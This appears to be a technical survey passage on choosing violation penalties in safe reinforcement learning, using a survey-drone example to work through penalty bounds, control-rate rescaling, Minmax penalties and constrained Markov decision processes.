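Much of the early work on this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns from an expert's demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies a version in which a classifier is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner's reward depends on the classifier's output. One common formula makes this reward always positive, and another makes it always negative. Both leave the value of a finished episode at zero, often without the designer having chosen it.

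They showed the effect of positive rewards with a three-state example. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Their ideal classifier gives a reward of about 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the second and almost zero for going back from state 2 to state 1. The expert's route has a total return of 0.77. Going back once and repeating the first move before continuing to the goal raises the return to 1.06, so the learner prefers this detour to copying the expert.

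The experimental results supported this. On a simulated one-legged hopper, which has to stay upright, the classifier was fixed so that every action received the same positive reward. The learner reached about a third of the expert's score without demonstrations, solely because it was rewarded for surviving. On robot-arm tasks that reward a quick finish, the same positive formula failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. Formulas that allow both positive and negative rewards also had trouble. Early in training, the classifier easily tells the learner from the expert and gives mostly negative rewards, so the learner often ends the episode early.

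Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, in place of the implicit zero. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains that this removes the biases towards both avoiding and reaching the end, though the designer has to add the extra end states to the environment. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) addresses the same biases through the shape of the reward instead.

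With a hand-written reward, the designer can set the end value directly, as Thomas and colleagues do with −C/(1 − γ). The designer can also choose the sign of the rewards to suit the task. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) keeps all rewards at or below zero in an aircraft landing task, where episodes usually end in success and the reward should discourage delay. The same choice would be dangerous for the survey drone, whose episodes can also end in a crash.

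A small test can reveal an unwanted bias before a large training run starts. *DERAIL* (2020) provides two environments with three states each, in which the agent can either move back and forth until time runs out or end the episode early. The reward for each step is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. An imitation learner with a built-in bias towards ending episodes early does well when the reward is −1 and badly when it is +1.

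#### Endings caused by a time limit

Training software often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps just to restart from a new situation. The learner should not treat this cut-off as a crash or a finish. If the drone is cruising at 30 metres at the step limit, future rewards are still worth about 70. A learner that treats the cut-off as a real ending trains its value estimate for that state towards 0.70, because it counts no reward after the last step.

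The usual correction is to keep adding γ times the estimated value of the next state when a time limit ends the episode, and to omit that term only for real endings. Reda and colleagues found that this led to significant improvements, especially for two simulated robots that often reached the limit. The penalty also needs to distinguish time limits from real endings. In the robot-training framework Isaac Lab, the reward term for early termination excludes episodes that ended because time ran out (*Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*).

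### Rescaling with the control rate

The effect of a per-step weight depends on the length of the step. So far the drone has made one decision per second (1 Hz). A three-second dip incurs three penalties at that rate and 150 at 50 Hz. If the designer adjusts the task reward for the shorter steps but leaves w at 5, the total undiscounted penalty for the dip rises from 15 to 750.

Leaving the task reward unadjusted too would preserve its balance with the per-step penalty, but both would become 50 times larger relative to a one-off crash penalty or finishing bonus. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) also point out in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* that an agent with a fixed discount factor γ becomes increasingly short-sighted as the steps get shorter. With a γ of 0.99 per step, a penalty four seconds away counts for 13% of its size at 50 Hz, compared with 96% at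 1 Hz. A drone that needs four seconds to brake may then start its dive because the violation is too heavily discounted to matter.

They give a rescaling that keeps the objective nearly the same. If a step lasts δ seconds, and γ and the rewards are defined per second, then

γ per step = γ^δ

reward per step = δ × reward per second

The per-step penalty weight is part of the reward and becomes δw. One-off amounts, such as an entry penalty, a crash penalty or a finishing bonus, do not change.

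| Quantity | 1 Hz | 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor per step | 0.99 | 0.999799 |
| Task reward per step at 30 metres | 0.70 | 0.014 |
| Per-step penalty | 5 | 0.1 |
| One-off crash penalty | 5 | 5 |
| Return from cruising at 30 metres forever | 70 | 69.7 |
| Discounted cost of a three-second dip | 14.85 | 14.78 |

Software that rescales rewards automatically may not treat one-off amounts separately. According to mjlab's *Rewards* documentation, this robot-training library multiplies every reward term by the step length by default. This is right for terms that apply throughout the flight, but the library's termination penalty applies on a single step, so at 50 Hz a weight of −5 becomes a penalty of 0.1. With a time penalty of 0.1 per second, crashing would then score better than any survey longer than about one second. To keep the full penalty of 5, a designer has to set the weight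 to −250 or switch off the scaling.

A penalty charged on entry needs no rescaling for a faster control rate, but the faster rate can still change how often the penalty applies. If a drone's altitude is sampled once a second, the drone can dip below 30 metres and return between readings without being penalised. Sampling at 50 Hz catches most of these dips, but noisy altimeter readings that fluctuate around 30 metres may also register as several entries in a second.

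The rescaling preserves the objective, but the objective can still be harder to learn at higher control rates. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) used discount factors of 0.99, 0.998 and 0.9996 for a simulated pendulum at 20, 100 and 500 Hz, which follow the formula. Standard methods still performed worse at the higher rates, and the paper attributes this to noisier estimates of how to improve the policy. For methods that learn a value for each action, Tallec and colleagues give another reason: an action held for a very short time barely changes the return, so estimation errors can hide which action is best. The designer should therefore retrain after changing the control rate, even if every number was converted correctly.

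When the length of a step varies, the evidence is less clear. In *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis and Sutton (2024) slightly correct the formulas above by discounting the first reward as well, since each reward arrives at the end of its step. With equal steps, this multiplies every return by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same. In their simulated motor task with irregular steps, the corrected version never did worse after tuning and sometimes did much better. However, both versions multiplied each reward by the length of its step, so the comparison doesn't test whether that multiplication helps. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) tested it on control tasks and a trading task with irregular steps. In most cases, the multiplication made results worse or made no statistically significant difference.

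## Calculating how large the penalty must be

A penalty is guaranteed to be large enough if the best flight that breaks the limit has a lower return than the worst flight that keeps to it. The required size depends on the range of the task reward, how long a drone can keep collecting reward after a violation becomes unavoidable but before it happens, and how strongly the learner discounts future reward. All the bounds below assume that training finds an exactly optimal policy and that the safe set is not empty. The bounds for deterministic systems also assume that the time to failure is bounded.

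### A bound from the range of the task reward

Thomas and colleagues derive their bound by comparing a safe action with an unsafe one. The largest and smallest task rewards are r_max and r_min, and H is the largest number of steps between an unsafe action and the violation it leads to. After the violation, the system receives −C instead of the task reward at every step forever.

Suppose the drone can start a dive that it cannot pull out of in time. At best, the dive earns r_max for H steps and −C from then on, so its return is at most

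[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ)

A safe action leaves the drone in the safe set, where it can stay forever. At worst it earns r_min at every step, for a return of r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore certain to be better if

r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H < r_min

Collecting the terms with γ^H on one side gives γ^H(C + r_max) > r_max − r_min, and so

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The drone's task reward lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, γ^H is 0.904, so C must exceed 0.106 per step. A reward of −C at every step from the violation onward has a discounted sum of −C/(1 − γ), so a single penalty of 10.6 at the moment of the violation is equivalent.

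| γ | H (steps) | Penalty per step | As a single charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 0.041 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.653 | 65.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 193 | 1,930 |

In the last row, discounting reduces the penalty to about 0.5% of its full size when valued from the start of the dive, so the penalty must be very large to affect the learner's behavior.

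H counts steps, so the bound also depends on the control rate. A four-second dive takes 4 steps at 1 Hz and 200 steps at 50 Hz. If the designer leaves γ at 0.99 per step, the bound rises from 0.041 to about 6.5 times the largest task reward per step. If the designer rescales γ as in the previous section, γ^H stays at 0.96 and the bound does not change relative to the task reward.

The level of the task reward matters as well as its range. For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the bound is 0.106 × r_max − 1.106 × r_min, which is about ten times as sensitive to the smallest reward as to the largest. If the drone's task reward is −h/100, which ranges from −1 to 0, C must exceed 1.106 per step, or 110.6 as a one-time penalty. The worst safe flight then returns −100, and the dive must return less than that.

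*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the same comparison to offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner has only a fixed set of recorded data. The comparison determines how far the learner must lower its value estimates for unsafe actions so that they rank below its estimates for safe ones.

### The bound in a learning algorithm

A designer usually knows the range of the reward but not H. Thomas and colleagues built the bound into an algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), that treats H as a setting. The algorithm trains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward. After each episode, it refits them, recomputes C from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far, and simulates runs of H steps from states the system has visited. It then trains the policy on a mixture of real and simulated steps, so the learner can learn to avoid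 a violation from simulation without committing it in reality.

To account for errors in the model's predictions, the theory assumes that the model returns a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and that the learner values each action by the worst state in the set. If some action still has a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the policy is sure to pick a safe action. This guarantee doesn't cover the algorithm used in the experiments, which averages over the networks' predictions because taking the worst case made it too cautious and harmed exploration.

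Those experiments used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each earned reward for moving forward, minus a small cost for effort. Falling over ended the episode, or in the cheetah's case touching the ground with its head. All runs used γ = 0.99 and H = 10, with five random seeds per algorithm. The comparison methods were

- MBPO, which is the same algorithm with C = 0, and a version of MBPO that restores the survival bonus
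- Recovery RL, which learns a separate policy for getting out of danger
- three methods that learn to estimate risk and then penalise it or constrain it.

Thomas and colleagues plotted each method's return against its total number of violations during training. SMBPO matched or beat the returns of Recovery RL and the three risk-estimating methods with a fraction of their violations. Part of that advantage may come from its learned model, which those four methods lack. MBPO also has the model, so comparing it with SMBPO is more informative about the penalty. MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but committed more violations. SMBPO still committed some violations during training. Setting C higher by hand reduced them further but slowed learning.

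### A finite penalty that no larger one improves on

The finite-penalty theorem of Massiani and colleagues covers both continuous and discrete time. Let T be the upper bound on the time to failure, and let p* be the penalty above which every optimal policy is safe and solves the constrained problem.

The proof compares values inside and outside the safe set. Raising the penalty lowers the value of every unrecoverable state, because failure comes within T steps and discounting can shrink the penalty by a factor of γ^T at most. The value of a safe state can't fall below what the best safe policy earns from there. At some finite penalty, every unrecoverable state therefore has a lower value than every safe one, by enough to outweigh the reward for the step that leaves the safe set. An optimal policy then stays in the safe set and never incurs the penalty. Raising the penalty further doesn't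 change the optimal behaviour, but it can make that behaviour harder to learn.

In continuous time, the threshold is

p* = (Rτ − V_low)e^(T/τ) − Rτ

Here R is the highest task reward in any unrecoverable state, V_low is the lowest value of any safe state under the best safe policy, and τ is the learner's horizon, defined by γ = e^(−1/τ). A γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 99.5 steps, and a γ of 0.9 gives about 9.5. The required penalty grows exponentially with T/τ, the time to failure measured in horizons.

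Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can rest without losing more. If it instead drives off the near edge, it earns 1 per unit of time while it falls, then breaks when it lands. The formula is exact for this example. If crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time and the horizon is 1, the penalty must be above 4.4 for a fall lasting 1 unit, above 39 for 3 units, and above 295 for 5 units.

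Lengthening the horizon lowers p* only up to a point. For the fall of 1 unit, p* is 59 with a horizon of 0.2 and 4.3 with a horizon of 2, but it rises again to 5.9 with a horizon of 100. A robot with a long horizon counts more of the reward lost by crossing the shelf, so it has more to gain by jumping.

#### The formula applied to the drone

The discrete-time version is

p* = [R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_low]/γ^T

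where r_out is the highest task reward for an action that leads outside the safe set, and r_in is the lowest for an action that stays inside. A designer who knows only that the drone's task reward lies between 0 and 1 has to set R and r_out to 1, and r_in and V_low to 0. With γ = 0.99 and T = 10, the result is 12.7, compared with 10.6 from Thomas and colleagues.

The larger figure is based on 12 rewarded steps for the doomed drone, and the smaller one on 10. One of the extra steps is the action that takes the drone into the unrecoverable state. Thomas and colleagues measure H from that state in their assumption, but in their proof they start counting at the action before it. Using H + 1 in their bound corrects for this and gives 11.7. The other extra step is the violation itself. Massiani and colleagues subtract the penalty from the task reward, so the drone still collects that reward on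 the violating step, whereas in Thomas and colleagues' bound −C replaces it.

Both figures are very conservative for this drone. A drone that starts at 100 metres can come down and cruise at 30 metres for a return above 60, so the true V_low is above 60, not 0. With that value, the formula gives a negative p*, so any positive penalty is enough. This agrees with the earlier finding that ending the episode at the threshold deters the drone even at w = 0. The 12.7 is so high because it assumes the designer knows nothing about the drone except its range of rewards.

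#### Violations that the drone survives

The bounds so far assume that a violation is final. A drone that dips to 28 metres can climb back and go on earning, and Massiani and colleagues note that the penalty must then be larger to cover what the system can collect afterwards. In the worst case, an unsafe flight earns r_max at every step and pays w only once, H steps after the unsafe action. It returns less than the worst safe flight if

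r_max/(1 − γ) − wγ^H < r_min/(1 − γ)

which for the drone means w > 100/0.904, or about 110.6.

Knowledge of the task again greatly reduces the penalty required. If the drone is already cruising at 30 metres and loses w for every second it spends below that height, any w above 0.30 is enough, because no second of flight at any height then earns more than 0.70. A drone that is still descending needs a somewhat larger w, since overshooting 30 metres gets it to a low altitude sooner. The w of 5 in the earlier examples is well above what this drone needs, though far below the worst-case figure.

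#### When the assumptions fail

A smooth model of a machine can violate the assumption of a bounded time to failure. For example, a pendulum that leans just past the angle its motor can hold will fall, but the closer it starts to that angle, the longer it takes, with no upper limit. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are often useful for control, but that real systems don't show the arbitrarily long delays before failure that the models predict.

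The assumption of exact optimisation is harder to defend. The proof relies on the values of safe states not depending on the values of states outside the safe set, but a neural network that approximates these values can let errors spread between the two groups. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case.

### Task rewards that raise the required penalty

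The task reward can change p* by orders of magnitude even when the machine and the limit stay the same. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simplified satellite that can thrust weakly towards or away from a planet. The satellite fails if its distance from the planet falls to 1 or reaches 15, in arbitrary units. They divided distance and speed into a grid of 401 by 301 states and computed the optimal values for different penalties and three task rewards. The discount factor was only 0.6, so a penalty nine steps ahead counted for 1% of its size.

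| Task reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 for resting at the equilibrium distance of 10, otherwise 0 | Any positive amount |
| 1 for being within 1 unit of that distance, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 for moving fast, minus a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

With the sparse reward for resting at equilibrium, the satellite earns reward only if it survives. It can reach equilibrium from every safe state, so the optimal policy would be safe even without a penalty. The second reward, for being near the right distance, also goes to a satellite moving too fast to be saved. Some states from which failure is unavoidable therefore have a higher value than some safe states until the penalty reaches 111, about a hundred times the reward for one step. The third reward is reduced by speed and thrust, so a satellite that is in danger but still recoverable can get a lower return by staying safe than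 by failing.

Massiani and colleagues advise making rewards positive inside the safe set and negative outside it, because such rewards never increase the required penalty, while rewards with the opposite signs can. The survey drone's original task reward goes against this advice because it is highest below 30 metres. The designer could cap the reward at 0.70, so that the drone gains nothing by going lower. Any positive w is then enough for a drone already cruising at 30 metres.

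The discrete formula also shows how much smaller the penalty can be when the designer penalises the earlier of two linked failures. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps between the unrecoverable state and the violation, p* for the drone is about 2,150. If the designer counts entry into the unrecoverable state as the failure and ends the run there, T becomes 0 and p* falls to 2.1. The speed-dependent altitude condition can detect when the drone enters that state.

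### The Minmax penalty for random environments

In a random environment, the same action may lead to a violation only sometimes. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks without discounting that end either at a goal or in an unsafe terminal state. It defines a policy as safe if it minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending from every state, even if that probability isn't zero. The paper then looks for the *Minmax penalty*, the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe.

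Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The *diameter* D is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it. The *controllability*, written K here, measures how much the choice of policy affects the outcome. For each pair of different policies, one finds the state where their probabilities of a safe ending differ most, and K is the smallest of these differences. The reward for an unsafe ending must be below

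(r_min − r_max) × D/K

and also no higher than r_min. The numerator limits how much task reward a policy could gain by taking risks. Dividing by K allows for the fact that a riskier policy may raise the probability of the penalty only slightly.

As written, the definition of controllability makes K zero in many environments, and the formula then gives no finite penalty. For example, if a drone can survey a field equally safely from the east or the west, two policies that differ only in this choice have the same probability of a safe ending everywhere. The minimum should cover only pairs of policies whose probabilities of a safe ending differ.

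#### The chain-walk example

The paper's example has four states. From the start, one action usually leads to a middle state on the way to the goal, and the other usually leads to the unsafe state. With probability p, each action has the other's effect. From the middle state, each step reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise stays put. Every step gives a reward of −1, except that the designer chooses the reward for entering the unsafe state.

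At p = 0, the route to the goal gives a total reward of −2, so it is the better choice only if an unsafe ending gives less than −2. The formula gives the same threshold of −2, since the reward range is 1, D is 2 and K is 1.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that the formula is exact, so that any unsafe reward above the calculated value makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards are. Their own example contradicts this at p = 0.25. The expected reward for getting from the middle state to the goal is −1/0.75 = −1.33, and the reward for reaching the middle state is −1, so the whole route totals −2.33. The choice of action only changes the odds between this route and the unsafe ending, so an unsafe reward of −3 is low enough. But D is still 2 and K is now 0.5, so the formula gives −4 and the theorem wrongly implies that −3 is too weak.

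The sparse-reward satellite example also casts doubt on the claim, because any positive penalty was enough there. That example is deterministic and discounted, so it lies outside the theorem's setting, but the chain can reproduce the result. Suppose p = 0 and the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. The formula again gives −2, but the safe route returns 1, so an unsafe reward of −0.01 is already lower than necessary.

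The formula is therefore best read as a sufficient penalty rather than the smallest one. A later poster by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), also titled *ROSARL*, is consistent with this. They no longer equate the Minmax penalty with a single formula, but give lower and upper bounds for it. They also state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

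#### Estimating the penalty during training

The practical method sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest state values the learner has estimated so far, which avoids calculating D and K. This amounts to setting K to 1, although in a random environment the penalty can still grow as accidents lower the value estimates. In a small grid world with lava, the learned penalty increased as the agent's movements became more random.

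Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where any collision ended the episode. The robot crashed often when trained with a standard algorithm that received −1 for a collision, and also with two algorithms that set a limit of zero collisions. When the standard algorithm used the learned penalty instead, the robot crashed far less but also collected less reward. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same rule as a general method that adds no settings to tune.

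### Small probabilities of violation

Even in a random environment, some policies may never break the limit. Setting the penalty is difficult when an unsafe policy breaks it only rarely. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models an AI agent that can ask a human for oversight, handles this by assuming a minimum probability η that any unsafe policy will commit a violation.

The derivation is short. Let G_max and G_min be the largest and smallest possible task returns. A safe policy returns at least G_min and pays no penalty. An unsafe one returns at most G_max and pays w with probability η or more, so its expected return is at most G_max − wη. Every safe policy is better than every unsafe one if

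w > (G_max − G_min)/η

The drone's task return lies between 0 and 100. If the least risky unsafe policy breaks the limit with probability 0.001, the penalty w must exceed 100/0.001 = 100,000. The bound has the same form in *The Oversight Game*, where the range of returns comes from the costs of asking for oversight and providing it.

If the learner discounts the penalty, η should be the probability of a violation before the run stops, under the random-stopping interpretation of γ. The probability of a violation at some point in an endless flight would be too high, because discounting reduces the penalty for a violation an hour from now to almost nothing. For a violation that can only happen at 69 seconds, accounting for discounting halves η and doubles the required w to 200,000.

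The 100,000 is again a worst case, because it compares an unsafe flight that earns 100 with a safe flight that earns nothing. To deter a particular unsafe policy, w only has to exceed the extra task return that policy earns over the best safe one, divided by its probability of a violation. For example, if a shortcut under a power line raises the return by 2 and has a 0.1% chance of taking the drone below the limit, a w above 2,000 deters it.

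Thomas and colleagues sketch a version of their bound for random dynamics that leads to nearly the same number. They let an acceptable action fail with probability up to p, and assume that any other action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting formula divides by qγ^H − p. They also note that q can't be larger than p under their definitions, which makes the divisor negative and leaves no penalty that works. The derivation does succeed if acceptable actions never fail and all others fail within H steps with probability q or more. The bound is then

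C > (r_max − r_min)/(qγ^H) − r_max

With q = 0.001 and H = 10, the drone's penalty must be about 1,105 per step, or 110,500 if applied once. Most of the difference from 100,000 comes from discounting the penalty over ten steps.

#### When there is no smallest probability

The margin may not exist, although it is easy to assume that it does. Suppose gusts move the drone up or down by at most 6 metres, with a new gust every second. Aiming for 36 metres is then perfectly safe. Aiming slightly lower is unsafe, but the probability of a violation can approach zero as the target approaches 36 metres, so η is zero and the bound is infinite.

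Whether a finite penalty works anyway depends on how common the strongest gusts are. If all gusts up to 6 metres are equally likely, aiming x metres below 36 earns an extra x/100 per second and causes a violation with probability x/12. For any w above 0.12, the expected penalty exceeds the gain, however small x is. If the likelihood of a gust instead falls linearly from its peak at zero to nothing at 6 metres, the probability of a violation is x²/72, which for small x is tiny compared with the gain. The best policy then aims 0.36/w metres too low, so no finite w removes the error completely. The error is about 7 centimetres at w = 5 and less than a millimetre at w = 500.

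Removing this last bit of risk would require an infinite penalty. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the zero-violation problem as the limit of a constrained problem in which the allowance is zero or the cost is infinite. In its formulation, an action is safe only if every state it could lead to is in the safe set, so the possibility of a bad gust makes an action unsafe, however unlikely the gust is.

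If gusts follow a bell curve, a violation is possible at every altitude, so the safe set is empty and even an infinite penalty cannot bring the probability of a violation to zero. Planning researchers face the same situation when a route may contain unavoidable dead ends, and they often put a finite penalty on reaching one. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) points out that the size of this penalty has no clear relationship to the failure probability of the resulting plan. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel likewise say the penalty gives an operator only implicit control over the balance between safety and efficiency.

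## Setting the penalty when some risk remains

When gusts make some violations unavoidable, Massiani and colleagues expect their results not to hold, and suggest capping the risk instead of penalising failures. A penalty still deters risk, but its size determines how much risk the optimal policy takes, and some levels of risk can't be reached with a penalty of any size.

### The penalty as an exchange rate

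Suppose the designer subtracts w once from every flight that breaks the 30-metre limit. The expected penalty is then w times the probability of a violation, and the learner maximises

expected task return − w × probability of a violation

The weight w sets how much task return offsets a given amount of risk. At w = 500, each percentage point of risk reduces the reward by 5 units, so the reward favors a riskier flight if its task return rises by more than 5 units per added percentage point.

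For example, a drone might survey a windy valley by any of three routes. The table gives each route's undiscounted task return per flight and its score after the penalty at three weights.

| Route | Task return | Probability of a violation | Score at w = 400 | Score at w = 526 | Score at w = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 2% | 92.0 | 89.5 | 88.0 |
| Middle | 93 | 0.8% | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.2 |
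| High | 90 | 0.1% | 89.6 | 89.5 | 89.4 |

The low and high routes tie when 100 − 0.02w = 90 − 0.001w, which gives w ≈ 526. The low route is best below that weight, and the high route is best above it. Raising w from 520 to 530 cuts the risk from 2% to 0.1%, but raising w beyond that does not reduce it further.

This is what an operator should want if a violation has a known price. If each violation leads to a fine of 10,000 euros and a unit of return is worth 20 euros, then w = 500 is correct and the drone should take the low route, despite the 2% risk. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, accept penalties for such soft preferences. They object to using them for non-negotiable requirements, such as a regulator's rule that at most 1% of flights may break the limit. That rule doesn't set an exchange rate between violations and return, so the designer has to guess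 one. They also warn that a penalty makes it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Here, lowering w from 530 to 520, which looks like routine tuning, makes violations twenty times as likely.

### Why no weight leads to the middle route

Under the 1% rule, the middle route is the best single route, because the low one is too risky and the high one earns less. But the middle route outscores the low one only if the weight w is above 583, and outscores the high one only if w is below 429, so no weight gives it the highest score.

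Plotting each route as a point, with risk on the horizontal axis and task return on the vertical axis, shows why. For a given w, all points with the same score lie on a line of slope w. The best route is the first point this line touches as it slides down from above. A steep line touches the high route first, and a shallow one touches the low route first. The middle route lies slightly below the line between the other two, so the sliding line always meets one of them first. The points it can touch first lie on the upper edge of the *convex hull*, the outline a rubber band would form around all the points.

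Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small example in which the task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin x at or below a cap. With a cap of 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees, where cos x is 0.87. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x. If c is below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, where sin x is twice the cap. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0 degrees, where sin x is well below the cap but cos x rises to 1. If c is exactly 1, both ends give the same penalised value, and 30 degrees gives a higher one.

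Not every task has such a gap. Suppose gusts vary the drone's height with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the drone is penalised w for each second below the limit. Its return before penalties falls steadily as it cruises higher, while the risk falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Each risk level below 50% is therefore optimal for a different w. The drone spends 1% of its seconds below the limit when w = 0.75, and 0.1% when w = 5.9.

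Even then, the weight alone doesn't determine the risk level. At w = 5, a drone flying at the optimal height violates the threshold in 0.12% of seconds. If the gusts become twice as strong and the designer retrains the drone with the same weight, the rate rises to 0.26%. The drone flies higher than before, but climbing high enough to restore the old rate would reduce the return too much.

The designer must therefore search for the penalty weight, and each attempt can take a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues trained a neural network under the requirement that at least half of its parameters be zero. They needed seven runs to find a penalty weight that met the target without overshooting it by much. In a classification task with a required average prediction, every penalty weight they tried either missed the target or overshot it and lost accuracy.

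*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) reports a similar problem in simulated control tasks, where each system had to reach a goal and avoid unsafe areas while keeping a cost such as energy use low. The paper compares a standard algorithm, run with a grid of different weights, with a new method that treats reaching the goal as a requirement. The new method beat the best trade-offs that any of the weights produced. Some of that advantage could come from better training, but the paper also proves, for a simple example, that no choice of weights gives the optimal policy. The theory assumes deterministic dynamics, so it doesn't cover risk from gusts.

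### Constrained Markov decision processes

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the task reward and the cost of violations separate and puts a cap on the cost. As Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, explain, the cap usually applies to a total, expected or discounted cost. For the drone, the problem is

maximise the expected task return over all policies with P(violation) ≤ 0.01

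The cost is 1 at the first violation of a flight and 0 at every other step, so its expected total over a flight is the probability of a violation during that flight.

A policy that chooses its route at random can solve this problem better than the middle route does. If the drone takes the low route on 47% of flights and the high route on the other 53%, its overall risk is 1% and its average return is 94.7, compared with 93 for the middle route. On the plot, mixtures of two routes lie on the straight line between them. Massiani and colleagues point out that constrained problems generally need random policies like this one, whereas an unconstrained problem always has an optimal policy without randomness.

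The mixture is acceptable if the 1% limit applies to the fleet's average risk. But each flight on the low route still has a 2% risk, so if the limit applies to every flight once its route is known, the middle route is the best choice.

No fixed weight makes the mixture score higher than every alternative either. At w ≈ 526, the low route, the high route and every mixture of them have the same score, so a learner using that weight could still fly the low route every time.

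#### A correct penalty with unsafe optimal policies

Massiani and colleagues give an even simpler example. An agent can stay in a safe state and earn nothing, or leave, earn a reward of 1, and then fail. If it leaves with probability θ and the discount factor is 0.1, the expected discounted reward and the discounted risk are both 0.1θ. With risk capped at 0.01, the best policy leaves with probability 0.1.

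The penalty p arrives one step after the reward, so the penalised return is

0.1θ(1 − 0.1p)

If p is below 10, the agent should always leave, and if p is above 10, it should never leave. At p = 10 the return is zero for every θ. This is the only penalty at which the best constrained policy is also optimal for the penalised problem, but so is the policy that always fails. The value of 10 depends on the example counting the failure one step before applying the penalty. If both happened at the same step, the correct penalty would be 1, and every θ would still give the same return.

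*Strong duality*, a property of constrained Markov decision processes, holds in the route example, although the two seem to conflict. It means that the best return in the constrained problem equals the smallest value, over all w, of the best score in the penalised problem plus w times the permitted risk. In the example, this sum is smallest at w ≈ 526, where the best score is 89.5. Adding 526 × 0.01 gives 94.7, the return of the 47:53 mixture.

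This is consistent with strong duality, which concerns the best return. Strong duality guarantees that at least one policy with the best penalised score meets the cap and solves the constrained problem, but other policies with the same score can break the cap, as the low route does. The equality also depends on allowing random policies. If the drone must fly the same route every time, the best return under the cap is 93, and a gap of 1.7 remains.

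#### A task that needs two requirements at once

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that the problem also arises without any danger. Their agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and at a site it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at base. If it chooses between its two available moves by coin flip, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

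Suppose the agent instead earns 1 for each step at base and λ for each step at either site. If λ is below 1, it returns to base after every visit and spends only half its time at the two sites together, which is too little. If λ is above 1, it stays at one site forever. At λ = 1, every policy earns the same. Setting different rewards for the two sites only makes the agent ignore the site with the lower reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the weights while the agent operates, so that it alternates between policies and meets both requirements over time.

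A cap of exactly zero is different because zero risk is the left-hand end of the trade-off curve. If the curve isn't infinitely steep there, every steep enough line touches it at that end. So a finite penalty can be enough for zero violations, and any larger penalty also works. Any w above 526 leads to the high route for the same reason. Zeitler and colleagues cite a related theorem for random systems with finitely many states. Under this theorem, if some policy is certain never to leave a set of allowed states, a suitable reward makes an ordinary learner's optimum equal to the constrained one.

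### Counts, shares and probabilities

The 1% rule in the route example caps the probability that a flight ever breaks the limit. A per-second penalty instead limits the expected discounted number of violations, and a flight log may give only the share of seconds spent in violation. These three numbers can differ greatly for the same policy.

For a flight of T seconds, the average share and the probability of any violation satisfy

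share ≤ P(at least one violation) ≤ T × share

The upper limit comes from the earlier rule, known as the *union bound*, that the probability of any violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, here T × share. The lower limit holds because a flight can have at most T seconds in violation. On a ten-minute flight, a share of 0.1% is therefore compatible with any probability from 0.1% to 60%.

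The table compares four patterns of violation on ten-minute flights, all with the same share of seconds in violation. Violations in different seconds are independent of each other in every row except the second.

| When violations happen | Share of seconds | Probability of any violation | Expected discounted count (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 0.1% | 45% | 0.10 |
| In a single 20-second dip, at a random time | 0.1% | 3% | 0.09 |
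| Only in the first minute | 0.1% | 45% | 0.45 |
| Only in the last minute | 0.1% | 45% | 0.002 |

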